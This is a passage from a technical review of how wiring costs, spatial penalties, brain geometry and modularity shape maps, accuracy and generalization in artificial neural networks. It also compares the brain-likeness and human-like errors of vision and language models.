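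The training images affected the late layer most. Natural photographs produced realistic maps in both layers, while noise or simple artificial patterns produced only the V1-like map. In animals, too, later visual areas depend more than V1 on what the animal sees. *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex* (Ringach, 2007) notes that the basic maps in V1 form without normal visual experience, and proposes that the arrangement of cells in the retina determines them. Blauch and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys that had never seen faces did not develop face-selective regions. Training in these networks therefore probably corresponds to a mixture of evolution, early development and learning.

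### Maps and human errors in recognizing objects

A convolutional network detects the same features everywhere in an image, so it is poorly suited to studying how a map affects behaviour. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) instead let every unit learn its own weights and penalized differences between the weights of neighbouring units. The penalty is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between neighbours' weights, multiplied by a strength α. They penalized differences in weights instead of responses because units with different weights can still respond together if the features they detect often occur together.

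Networks trained with a smoothness penalty on 565 categories of natural images developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, as well as clusters of units selective for faces, places and tools. Networks with the same structure but no smoothness penalty developed scattered preferences and no map, so the images and task alone were not enough to create one.

The smooth networks also had more varied units in the centre of the sheet than at the edges, although nothing in the design favoured the centre. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them. At α = 10, removing the quarter of units in the most uniform regions lowered accuracy from 36% to 29%, while removing the quarter in the most varied regions lowered it to 10%. The penalty therefore caused a map to form, but where the map was most detailed depended on the training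 images.

To test whether the maps made the networks' errors more human-like, Lu and colleagues showed 30 people objects from 16 categories. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. For each category, they made an accuracy map showing how well people recognized it at each position, and they made the same maps for the networks. They first correlated the human and network maps directly, but a general advantage for central objects could raise this correlation. They then removed that advantage by testing whether the categories differed from each other in the same way for people and networks.

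| Network | Accuracy | Estimated energy use | Match with human maps | Match in category differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 10.4 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Separate weights, no penalty | 36.9% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Separate weights, α = 10 | 36.0% | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Separate weights, α = 100 | 35.8% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Limit set by variation among people | – | – | 0.87 | 0.67 |

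Energy use is given relative to the network with separate weights and no penalty. Lu and colleagues estimated it from the size of the units' inputs and outputs. They did not penalize energy use during training, so its reduction was a side effect of penalizing differences between neighbours.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from giving up shared weights, and the smoothness penalty lowered accuracy by only about another point. Separate weights also account for most of the improvement in the direct match with human maps. For the category differences, which are a better test of human-like errors, the penalty at α = 10 contributed more than separate weights did. The best networks still remained far below the limit.

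Networks can form brain-like maps without this match. The label-free networks of Margalit and colleagues had a direct correlation of −0.08 with the human maps, although their training images and architecture also differed from those of Lu and colleagues. When Lu and colleagues trained their networks without labels, similar maps formed, but the match in category differences fell to −0.01. Lu and colleagues suggest that heavily cropping and otherwise altering the images in this kind of training may disrupt information about where objects usually appear, or that the network needs category labels while it learns.

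### Maps in language models

Vision models get part of their layout from the image, because designers place each unit according to the part of the image it receives. Text has no such layout, but Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, still obtained maps in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They placed its units on two-dimensional sheets and trained it to predict the next piece of text, with a penalty when nearby units responded differently. The units formed clusters that responded to recognizable kinds of text and resembled the clusters for grammatical and semantic categories in the brain's language areas.

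The model built by Rathi and colleagues suggests that a single spatial objective can produce an organization similar to that of the human language system. They conclude that such an objective drives the human organization, but their model doesn't support this stronger claim because its penalty directly rewards clustering. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a method that instead limits units to local connections. In a large model trained to fill in missing words, this limit produced maps in every layer without significantly reducing performance.

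### Networks with the geometry of a real brain

Flat sheets leave out the actual positions of brain regions. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh and colleagues (2026) gave each of a recurrent network's 100 units the position of one region in the left hemisphere. The training loss included an ordinary penalty on the weights and a second term, one minus the correlation between each connection's strength and the closeness of the two regions it joins. Like the penalty of Margalit and colleagues, this term encourages an overall pattern and does not penalize each long connection separately.

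The networks had to remember a stimulus and respond when one of three later stimuli matched it. Only the units for visual regions received inputs, and only the units for a set of association regions, which combine information from several senses, produced answers. Beyh and colleagues compared these networks with networks that had the same input and output restrictions but no geometry, and with networks that had neither the restrictions nor the geometry.

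| Network | Accuracy | Training steps to reach stable performance | Match with fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 92% | 4,019 | about 0 |
| Restricted inputs and outputs | 74% | 21,150 | about 0 |
| Restricted inputs and outputs, with geometry | 76% | 11,729 | 5.5 |

The restrictions on inputs and outputs lowered accuracy. Adding geometry did not lower it further and nearly halved the training needed.

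The last column compares the networks with brain scans of 100 adults doing a memory task that was not used in training. Beyh and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scans each network's five main activity patterns could account for. The score is the number of standard deviations by which these patterns outperformed five random ones. It reflects which regions vary together, not the timing of their activity.

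The networks without restrictions were almost certain to fail this test, because nothing tied their units to particular brain regions. Beyh and colleagues therefore added a more informative control, in which they rotated the positions of the regions around a sphere so that each region took the place of another. Regions near each other still had similar connections, but the layout no longer matched the real brain. They trained five networks on each of 200 rearranged layouts, and these networks scored 3.4 on average. None of the rearranged layouts matched the brain scans as well as the true one. More than half of the match therefore comes from the smoothness that any such layout creates, and the rest depends on each region being in its real place.

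The networks' match with the brain scans depended more on their wiring than on task input. Beyh and colleagues fed random noise to the trained networks and compared the resulting patterns with those produced by the task. Most of the match with the scans was common to both sets of patterns, a smaller part was unique to the task patterns, and none was unique to the noise patterns. They attribute the shared part to geometry, although the noise passed through weights that had also learned the task.

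The partial loss of geometry mentioned earlier came in the last of three stages of learning. First, the networks' connections came to resemble the brain's geometry, while accuracy was zero and the match with the scans was near chance. Next, the match rose sharply, mostly before accuracy did. Finally, accuracy rose and the connections lost some of their resemblance to the geometry, but the match with the scans stayed high. When the connections resembled the geometry to the same moderate degree, the score for matching the scans was about 1.5 early in training and 6.3 later.

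Although the spatial penalty applied throughout, the networks developed longer connections, tighter local groups and a core of highly connected units during the last stage. Real brains also have these features.

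## Whether constrained networks generalize better

Networks that resemble the brain more closely do not necessarily perform better. On the memory task in the previous section, networks with the brain's geometry were less accurate than unconstrained networks.

A constraint can improve a network's ordinary accuracy, learning speed or out-of-distribution generalization without improving the other two. Ordinary accuracy is performance on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Learning speed is how little training or data a network needs to reach a given performance. *Out-of-distribution generalization* is correct performance on cases unlike those in training, including *compositional generalization*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, the networks that evolved under a wiring cost adapted to a changed task in far fewer generations, so they learned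 faster. Clune and colleagues scored them on the same 256 images throughout, so the experiment could not measure out-of-distribution generalization.

### Ordinary accuracy under a wiring penalty

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, found that a wiring penalty can raise ordinary accuracy. They placed 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible connections. During training, the network repeatedly dropped connections and grew the same number of new ones. The wiring-cost version penalized each connection's strength times its length and made new connections more likely between nearby units.

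The networks had to classify hand gestures, handwritten digits, or everyday activities such as walking and falling. The wiring cost raised accuracy on new examples for four kinds of recurrent network and three methods of regrowing connections. Networks with and without the cost had the same number of connections, so the gain did not come from having fewer. The wiring cost also worked better than ordinary penalties on absolute or squared weights.

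Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.01 in one type of network on the activity task. As the penalty increased, accuracy rose, stayed high over a middle range and then fell. Modularity (Q) and clustering peaked near that range and also fell under stronger penalties. Removing one module harmed the recognition of some activities much more than others, so the modules had partly different functions. The penalty changes both modularity and accuracy, so their rising together does not show that the modules caused the higher accuracy.

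Since the positions were random, the gain also can't come from a match between the layout and the data. Training could give any unit any role, so the layout only had to penalize some connections more than others.

### Inputs that match the senses

The layout matters more when it fixes which inputs a unit receives. Adorante, Spieler and Levina tested this in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), using recordings of spoken digits that a model of the inner ear had split into 700 channels ordered by sound frequency. In one version of their recurrent network, each neuron received 74 neighbouring channels; in the other, each received about as many picked at random from all 700. The wiring was fixed from the start, with no wiring penalty.

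They ran the same comparison on recordings of hand gestures, where each neuron received inputs for a single direction of motion or for a random mixture of directions. Every network already had a penalty on activity, so any difference between the two versions was in addition to the penalty's effect. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the single-direction inputs added.

| Comparison | Spoken digits | Gestures |
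|---|---|---|
| Original order of the inputs | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| Scrambled order | −0.5 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Least capable neurons | +1.0 (not significant) | +4.6 |
| Most capable neurons | +0.1 (not significant) | +2.5 |

For the second row, Adorante and colleagues rearranged the inputs in the same way in all training and test recordings before wiring the network. Each neuron still received the same number of inputs, with the same overlap between neurons, but the inputs to each neuron were no longer related. The advantage disappeared, so restricting the inputs was not enough to produce it.

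The restriction also had to suit the task. On the gestures, restricting each neuron to one direction helped, but restricting it to one patch of the image made no significant improvement. On recordings of still photographs moved in front of a camera, only the patch restriction helped. The movement was the same for every category of object, so direction carried no information about the category.

The last two rows concern how much a single neuron can compute. Each neuron contains memory units, which retain traces of past inputs for different lengths of time, and a small network that combines them. Adding memory units makes the neuron more capable without changing its connections. Adorante and colleagues conclude that capable neurons need matched inputs less. The gesture results support this only for the most capable neurons, because the advantage of matched inputs grew from 4.6 points with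 3 memory units to 7.4 with 13, then fell to 2.5 with 21. On the digits, none of the four differences in this test was significant, even for the simplest neurons.

Training length may explain part of this. The digit networks with 5 memory units gained 2.5 points from matched inputs when training stopped as soon as accuracy no longer improved, but only 1.0 point when it ran for the full 100 passes through the data. The two results come from separate runs, so the difference may be due to chance. But part of the benefit of matched inputs may be faster learning, which would matter less with longer training.

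Adorante and colleagues also connected every neuron to all 700 sound channels. These networks had many more weights but were 3 to 4 points less accurate on new recordings than networks with matched inputs. They also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, a sign of fitting accidental features of the training data. A sparsity penalty on the input weights raised test accuracy by 2.5 points, and many neurons came to respond to a limited band of frequencies. But 26 of the 110 neurons in one network ended up with no input from the sound.

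The remaining 1.2-point difference from the networks with matched inputs was not statistically significant, although the abstract calls it substantial. The gap between training and test accuracy, however, remained clearly larger. Sparsity therefore recovered much of the accuracy benefit but less of the protection against overfitting.

These results mostly concern ordinary accuracy. The test recordings come from people who were not in the training data (two speakers for the digits), but the same digits and gestures appeared in training.

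In an appendix, Adorante and colleagues tested whether modular wiring among the neurons improves accuracy. They grouped the neurons by the inputs they received and let each one connect only within its group, or mostly within it. A third version placed the neurons on a ring with many short connections and a few long ones. None of the three was consistently more accurate than random wiring. Adorante and colleagues suggest that modular wiring helps only when long connections are penalized, which they weren't in these networks, but they did not train networks with such a penalty to check. Another possible reason is that recognizing a spoken digit requires combining frequencies, so modules divided by frequency don't correspond to separate subproblems.

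### Starting weights from mouse cortex

In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used measurements from the visual cortex of a mouse instead of simplified layouts. The data combine recordings of neurons' activity with electron microscope images of the same cells. The main networks had 312 units, one for each recorded neuron in a small region.

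Shakiba and colleagues tested eleven combinations of starting weights, unit positions and penalties. The starting weights were either standard random ones or random ones scaled by how closely two neurons' activity was related. Units had the neurons' real positions, positions on an artificial grid, or no positions. The penalty on a connection could include communicability, or a separate penalty could make the whole distribution of communicabilities resemble the one in the mouse's wiring.

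The networks learned the goal task used by Achterberg and colleagues, a task that required judging which of two signals was stronger in noisy input, and a go/no-go task that required remembering whether to respond. The table gives average accuracies over 20 runs for seven of the eleven variants.

| Starting weights | Positions | Communicability | Goal task | Noisy signals | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
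| Standard | None | Not used | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Grid | In the penalty | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Real | In the penalty | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| From activity | Real | In the penalty | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| From activity, shuffled | Real | In the penalty | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| From activity | Grid | Matched to mouse | 96.3% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
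| From activity | Real | Matched to mouse | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |

The starting weights made the largest difference. If the five noise levels were equally common, a fifth of the trials in the second task contained no evidence for either answer, so the best possible score was about 90%, and all the networks whose starting weights came from activity were close to it. The real positions helped some networks with standard starting weights but made no significant difference to those that started from activity.

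Shuffling which neurons got which starting weights made no significant difference either, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on copying particular relationships between neurons. But when Shakiba and colleagues drew new starting values from the same distribution, accuracy on the second and third tasks fell to about chance. They infer that the specific pattern of values carries useful information, though a random shuffle should also destroy that pattern unless it moved each neuron's weights together. The two controls may also have differed in some other way, such as the overall scale of the weights.

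The comparison with the plain networks is weak. The go/no-go task has only two kinds of trial and requires a network to remember one of two signals for ten time steps. A plain recurrent network should be able to learn that, so accuracy that stays at 50% suggests a problem with training. Shakiba and colleagues report that training for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 gave no real improvement, so the plain networks were not simply slower to learn.

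The penalty is a likely cause. Shakiba and colleagues used the same strength, 0.3, for every variant, although the penalties differ greatly in size. If the penalty adds up absolute weights, as such penalties normally do, it starts at about 1,300 in the plain network, while the task loss from guessing between two answers is about 0.7. Training would then mainly shrink the recurrent connections, which the network needs for memory.

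Communicability between two units in a dense network of this size is only about 0.005 at first, so including it makes the penalty roughly 200 times weaker. This may explain why the third network in the table learned two tasks that the plain one did not. Positions also affect the size of the penalty, so the advantage of real positions over a grid could also come from a weaker penalty. Shakiba and colleagues chose the penalty strength in pilot experiments and say that moderate changes did not alter the overall pattern, but they did not tune it separately for each variant.

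Networks with standard starting weights, including those with a plain sparsity penalty, reached over 90% on the same goal task in Sheeran and colleagues' study. Shakiba and colleagues' plain networks therefore performed far below what this kind of network can do. Their results show that starting weights based on activity make training succeed under these settings, but not that the resulting networks outperform well-trained ordinary ones.

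Higher modularity also did not always come with higher accuracy. Networks with starting weights from activity, real positions and communicability in the penalty had a modularity (Q) of about 0.4 to 0.5. The networks with the highest accuracy on the goal task (last row of the table) were much less modular. The network in the third row was strongly modular but reached only 62.8% on that task.

None of this measures out-of-distribution generalization. The goal task has just 16 possible problems, and the same problems appear in training and testing.

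### Noise that produces modules

Modules might still help with cases unlike the training data. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) looked for a pressure that produces modules, then tested how modules affect generalization. Their task has four inputs and four outputs, with each output a different nonlinear function of one input. A network could solve it with four separate channels, or by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them later.

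Real neurons' firing usually varies more when they fire more. Qian and colleagues added random noise to each unit's activity h, with a variance of σ²|h|^α. This variance is constant at α = 0, proportional to activity at α = 1, as for spikes that occur at random, and proportional to the square of activity at α = 2. The networks, which had three hidden layers of 32 units, developed four separate channels at α = 1 and α = 2 but not at α = 0. Stronger noise made the channels clearer but increased the errors.

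The noise acts as a penalty on connections. A connection of strength W multiplies the noise of the sending unit by W, so the average squared error that it passes on is W² times the variance of the noise. The noise in different units is independent, so these errors add up to

σ² Σ W²|h|^α.

At α = 0, the activity drops out, leaving the ordinary penalty on squared weights. At α = 2, the penalty is σ² Σ W²h². With σ = 0.1, a connection of strength 3 then adds 0.01 × 9 × 4 = 0.36 if the sending unit's activity is 2, and 0.09 if it is 1. At α = 0, the connection adds 0.09 in both cases.

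The separate and rotated codes described earlier, which carry the same information, show why this favours modules. A penalty on weights alone is the same for both codes, but Σ W²h² averages 4 for the separate code and 6 for the rotated one, because the rotated code has larger baselines. Linear networks need no baselines, and Qian and colleagues found no modules in them at α = 2.

In a deeper network, noise also travels through all the later layers. Qian and colleagues ignored this and simply added one such term for each layer. The resulting penalty produced modules without any noise, and the other conditions they tried help to show why:

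- A penalty on squared weights alone produced no modules.
- A penalty on squared activity alone also led to modules but silenced some units permanently. The product avoids this, because a unit with weak outgoing connections has almost no penalty and can become active again.
- Units whose output levels off at high input became less modular under the product penalty than units whose output keeps rising.
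- Switching off 5% of units at random during training, a common technique called dropout, also produced modules. The noise this adds has a variance that grows with the square of activity.

Even with the penalty, the network mixed inputs where the task required it. In one version of the task, the second and third inputs had to be combined before the nonlinear functions, and the network mixed them only in its first layer. When they had to be combined after the functions, the network mixed them only in its last layer.

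Qian and colleagues derived the penalty from noise. The energy used by synaptic transmission also grows with both a neuron's activity and the strength of its connections, so saving energy might push a brain towards modules in a similar way.

### How much data modules require

The product penalty helps a network find a modular solution only with enough data. In experiments that varied the number of inputs, the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task.

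The network has to learn which inputs do not matter. To learn that the first output does not depend on the second input, it needs examples that are close together but differ in the second input. If "close together" means within a tenth of each input's range, one input has 10 intervals, two inputs have 100 combinations of intervals, and four have 10,000. Qian and colleagues estimate that each combination needs at least about as many examples as there are inputs, which gives roughly 10 examples for one input, 200 for two and 40,000 for four. A learner that knew from the start that each output depends on only one input would need about 10 examples in every case, because it could learn about all the functions from each example.

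The penalty therefore does not help the network learn from little data. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution may have discovered the modules over a much longer time, and that individual animals then benefit from them.

Once there were enough training examples for modules to form, networks with the product penalty made smaller errors under noise than networks with a penalty on squared weights, though both had trained without noise. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to the modules. In a network that mixes inputs, the influence of irrelevant inputs has to cancel exactly, and noise disturbs the cancellation. The robustness did appear together with the modules as the number of examples grew, but the penalty is derived from the error that this kind of noise causes, so training had directly reduced sensitivity to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit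 comes from the modules themselves.

### Modules and new combinations

To test compositional generalization, Qian and colleagues built modules into the network instead of letting them develop. Each of two inputs went to its own module, and later layers combined the modules' outputs. They compared this network with a fully connected one and with one that had a similar bottleneck in the middle but mixed the inputs before it. All three used only an ordinary weight penalty.

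The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)].

Training used only those points in a circle whose two inputs had the same sign, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The test points had inputs of opposite signs, such as (0.5, −0.5). The correct output is 0.37 for all three of these points. A network with separate modules can learn the effect of x₁ = 0.5 from the first training point and the effect of x₂ = −0.5 from the second, and combine them.

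The modular network's errors on the new combinations nearly matched its errors on the familiar ones. The other two networks fitted the training region but did much worse outside it. The modules had learned the squares of their inputs, up to scaling and an added constant. Modular networks also did far better than the others on functions built from random waves when training left out randomly chosen patches of the input space.

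A modular structure still did not guarantee the right answer. In two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted all the training data. Its modules can be thought of as squaring each input but keeping its sign, and its later layers as ignoring the sign of the sum. For (0.5, 0.5), the modules add 0.25 and 0.25 to get 0.5, and the output is 0.37, which is correct. For (0.5, −0.5), they add 0.25 and −0.25 to get 0, and the output is 1 instead of 0.37.

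This is the clearest evidence that modules improve out-of-distribution generalization, but the networks had the right modules from the start. Qian and colleagues did not test whether networks that became modular under the penalty generalize in the same way. The penalty also did not produce modules when data were scarce, which is when generalizing to unfamiliar combinations would be most useful. A physical constraint could provide this advantage only if it had already shaped the wiring, through evolution or earlier learning, to fit later tasks.

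### When a constraint helps

A modular network is a fully connected network with some weights fixed at zero, so the fully connected network can compute every function the modular one can. The modules help only by ruling out solutions, which is useful when many wrong solutions fit the training data. Qian and colleagues tested this by varying how much of the circle the training data covered. The modular network usually found the right function once the data covered half the circle. The other networks improved gradually and came close only when the data covered the whole circle, which left nothing new to generalize to.

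The constraint also has to rule out the wrong solutions and keep the right one. A wiring cost depends on distance, which has no direct connection to what a task requires. It favours useful inputs if signals that belong together arrive close together, as neighbouring sound frequencies do along the inner ear. When Adorante and colleagues scrambled their recordings so that neighbouring channels no longer had related frequencies, the same restriction became useless. Zhang and colleagues gave the units in their networks random positions, but this did not cause the same problem because training could determine what each unit did.

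Whether a constraint speeds up learning depends on the comparison. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, geometry nearly halved the training needed by networks with restricted inputs and outputs, but networks with no restrictions still learned fastest. Beyh and colleagues timed how long each network took to reach 95% of its own final accuracy, which was higher for the unrestricted networks, so these reached a higher accuracy in less time. Geometry seems to offset part of the difficulty of restricting where signals enter and leave. A brain can't avoid that difficulty, since signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly through its visual areas.

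## Brain-like and human-like results without physical costs

The networks in the previous sections often became more like brains when researchers penalized their wiring or activity. But networks trained without these penalties also resemble brains in some ways, so those results don't show that the penalties are necessary.

Calling a network brain-like or human-like can mean three things. Its units' responses to images may predict those of real neurons. It may make the same choices and errors as people. Or it may generalize well, giving correct answers on new cases whether or not a person would. Researchers measure these separately, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

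### Faces and objects in an ordinary network

Some patches of human visual cortex respond mainly to faces. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested whether a network would also process faces separately from other objects if nothing in its design encouraged this. Networks trained to recognize objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly on objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for each. As in the brain, the early stages processed all images and the final stages relied on components specialized for faces.

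Other image categories separated to varying degrees. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said in MIT News's *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the networks had divided themselves "without being given a face-specific nudge". She takes this as a sign that the brain has a separate face system because separation is the best solution to the problem.

These networks therefore developed functional specialization without a wiring cost. They did not develop a map, because their training had no spatial penalty or other incentive to place similar units near each other.

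Selective responses alone are weak evidence of specialization. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and showed it faces and 15 other classes of image. Some units in its last convolutional layer responded selectively to faces, although the shuffled network had learned nothing. A preference for faces can therefore arise without training or a physical cost, and it doesn't mean that a unit helps to recognize anyone.

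### Architecture and training images

A broader test is how well ordinary networks predict activity across visual cortex. Researchers show the same images to a network and to a person in a scanner, then model the response at each point in the brain as a weighted combination of the activity of the network's units. They fit the weights on one set of images and test the predictions on another.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, tested how well 224 vision networks predict responses in the later areas of human visual cortex. They chose networks that let them vary one property while keeping others the same. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain responses about equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained to match images with text. The training images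 made the largest and most consistent difference.

This is evidence that a brain-like design isn't necessary. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of an image in its first layer, which would require a lot of long wiring in a brain. An earlier survey led by Conwell, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), also found that leaving out convolution had very little effect. The training task did matter in that survey, where networks trained to name categories or to learn without labels predicted the brain best.

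Conwell and colleagues also give a reason to doubt how much these scores reveal. Many networks predicted the brain equally well although their internal representations clearly differed, which suggests that fitting a weight to every unit makes the comparison too flexible. The separate and rotated codes for two variables, described earlier, show how this can happen. If a brain region used the separate code, its first neuron would have the activity s₁ + 1. If a network used the rotated code, a weighted combination of its two units would reproduce that neuron exactly:

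s₁ + 1 = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 − 1.

The network would get a perfect score even though neither of its units behaves like the neuron. Physical costs often change how information is divided among units and where those units are located, as the spatial penalty did in Margalit and colleagues' networks, so equal scores do not show that the costs have no effect.

Another method, representational similarity analysis, tests whether images that produce similar responses in a brain also do so in a network. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used it to compare 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. Some networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real objects, but none fully captured how later areas do. For artificial objects, the networks fell short in both early and later areas. These results held across different architectures and training,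 and in networks with recurrent connections.

Researchers can also make the fitted comparison harder by changing the images. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* describes fitting the weights on about 9,000 natural photographs per person and then predicting brain responses to artificial images. Networks with similar scores on natural images can score differently on this test. It measures how well the fit between network and brain generalizes out of distribution, not whether the network itself recognizes unfamiliar images.

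Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which parts of a network account for its match with the brain. They broke the representations of many networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and checked which also appeared in networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. The shared dimensions matched human brain scans best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions barely lowered its similarity to the brain. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from what any good learner finds in natural images. The result leaves open whether the remaining dimensions matter for behaviour.

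### Convergence among large models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that images and text are both projections of the same world, so models that capture either one well should represent things similarly. They expect this similarity to increase with larger models and more varied data and tasks.

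One of Huh and colleagues' measures compares an item's nearest neighbours in two models. Suppose 1,000 photographs each have a caption. A vision model picks the ten photographs most similar to one of them, and a language model picks the ten captions most similar to that photograph's caption. If three of the chosen captions belong to chosen photographs, the overlap is 0.3. Chance would give about 0.01. The best match they found between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, well above chance but far from complete agreement.

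If different learners do arrive at the same representation, physical costs may matter less for what a brain represents. But rotating a code does not change the distances between items, so this measure also cannot distinguish the separate code from the rotated one.

Later work questions the convergence itself. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with the neighbour-overlap measure, and there is no consensus on what the models should converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent agreement is spurious, because larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. Similarity scores also depend on which features dominate a representation, and *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features, often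 the simpler ones, more strongly than others, which could bias comparisons with brains.

The hypothesis can also be tested against brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the common representation, whatever moves models towards it should also improve their match with brain activity. For vision, the evidence does not support the simplest form of this prediction.

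### When more accurate networks match the brain less well

In the 2010s, networks that recognized objects more accurately also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this was no longer true. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and took the neural predictions from Brain-Score, a public set of tests based mainly on monkey recordings. On three sets of recordings, predictions got worse as accuracy improved.

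Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with 135 networks and recordings of 95 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys fixated on many points around each image, so the recordings showed which parts of the image excited each neuron. Again, the best neural predictions got worse as accuracy rose. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as another with 84.9%. Training on more images, using transformers, learning without labels and training for robustness did not remove the trade-off.

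The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and contextual cues that accompany faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that fitted the neurons best often responded to the background. Linsley and colleagues therefore added a penalty for relying on different parts of an image than people do. They based the penalty on maps, collected through an online game, of the parts people found important in about 200,000 images. Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the others, but still explained only 50–60% of the variation in the neurons' activity. The improvement came from an inductive bias based on human behaviour, with no physical cost.

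The recorded neurons came from patches selected for their responses to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result, but the same trade-off appeared in the three Brain-Score datasets, whose neurons they had not selected this way.

The 135 networks differed in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of images. They scored each network on four visual areas in monkeys and on behaviour, which they measured by whether the network confused the same objects as primates do. A score of 1 is the highest possible given the noise in the data. Two curves summarize the results:

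behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

brain activity = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

C is the total computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The table gives the values of the two curves at three points.

| Training computation (operations) | Behaviour | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The match with behaviour keeps rising, while the match with brain activity levels off at 0.48. The last row is an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Even if they do, halving the remaining gap to a perfect behaviour score takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

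Linsley and colleagues found that networks' similarity to the brain declined, while Gokce and Schrimpf found that it levelled off. The difference may be because Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks in more uniform ways. Both results are evidence against the idea that greater accuracy alone will keep bringing networks closer to the brain. Learning without labels did not remove the plateau in Gokce and Schrimpf's tests.

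Their experiments also show that built-in inductive biases helped most when data were scarce. Convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer below, matched the brain fairly well before any training. Recurrent networks did well with few images. Transformers started lower and needed much more data, but eventually reached about the same level. The "ordinary" networks still had some constraints that resemble physical ones. Convolution restricts units to local connections, as a strong wiring cost would, and most of the networks trained with a small penalty on squared weights.

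A later study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), varied the size, amount of training and type of images for DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. The models came to match early sensory areas first and needed much more training data to match late and prefrontal areas. The areas matched last expand most during human development and have the thickest cortex, the least myelin and the slowest activity. The order in which the network came to match areas of the cortex is thus related to their physical properties. Those properties did not constrain the network, so the relation may reflect how much experience each area needs.

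### Shape, texture and human errors

People usually recognize objects by their shape. Geirhos and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) tested whether networks do too, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard convolutional network about 22% of the time.

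They then trained the same network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The network now chose the shape 81% of the time and became more robust to many kinds of image distortion. Changing the training images made its choices more human-like and also improved its generalization.

Size can also reduce the texture bias. *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters* (2023) reports that a very large transformer chose the shape 87% of the time. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* tests whether pairs of geometric shapes that people judge to be more different are also represented more differently inside two networks. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, predicted people's judgements far better than an older convolutional network.

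High accuracy on face photographs can still hide a failure to generalize. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could recognize faces from their geometry alone. Networks trained on photographs showed almost no ability to do so, even though photographs contain shape as well as colour and texture. Networks trained only on textureless faces readily recognized textured ones, so changing the training task can correct the failure.

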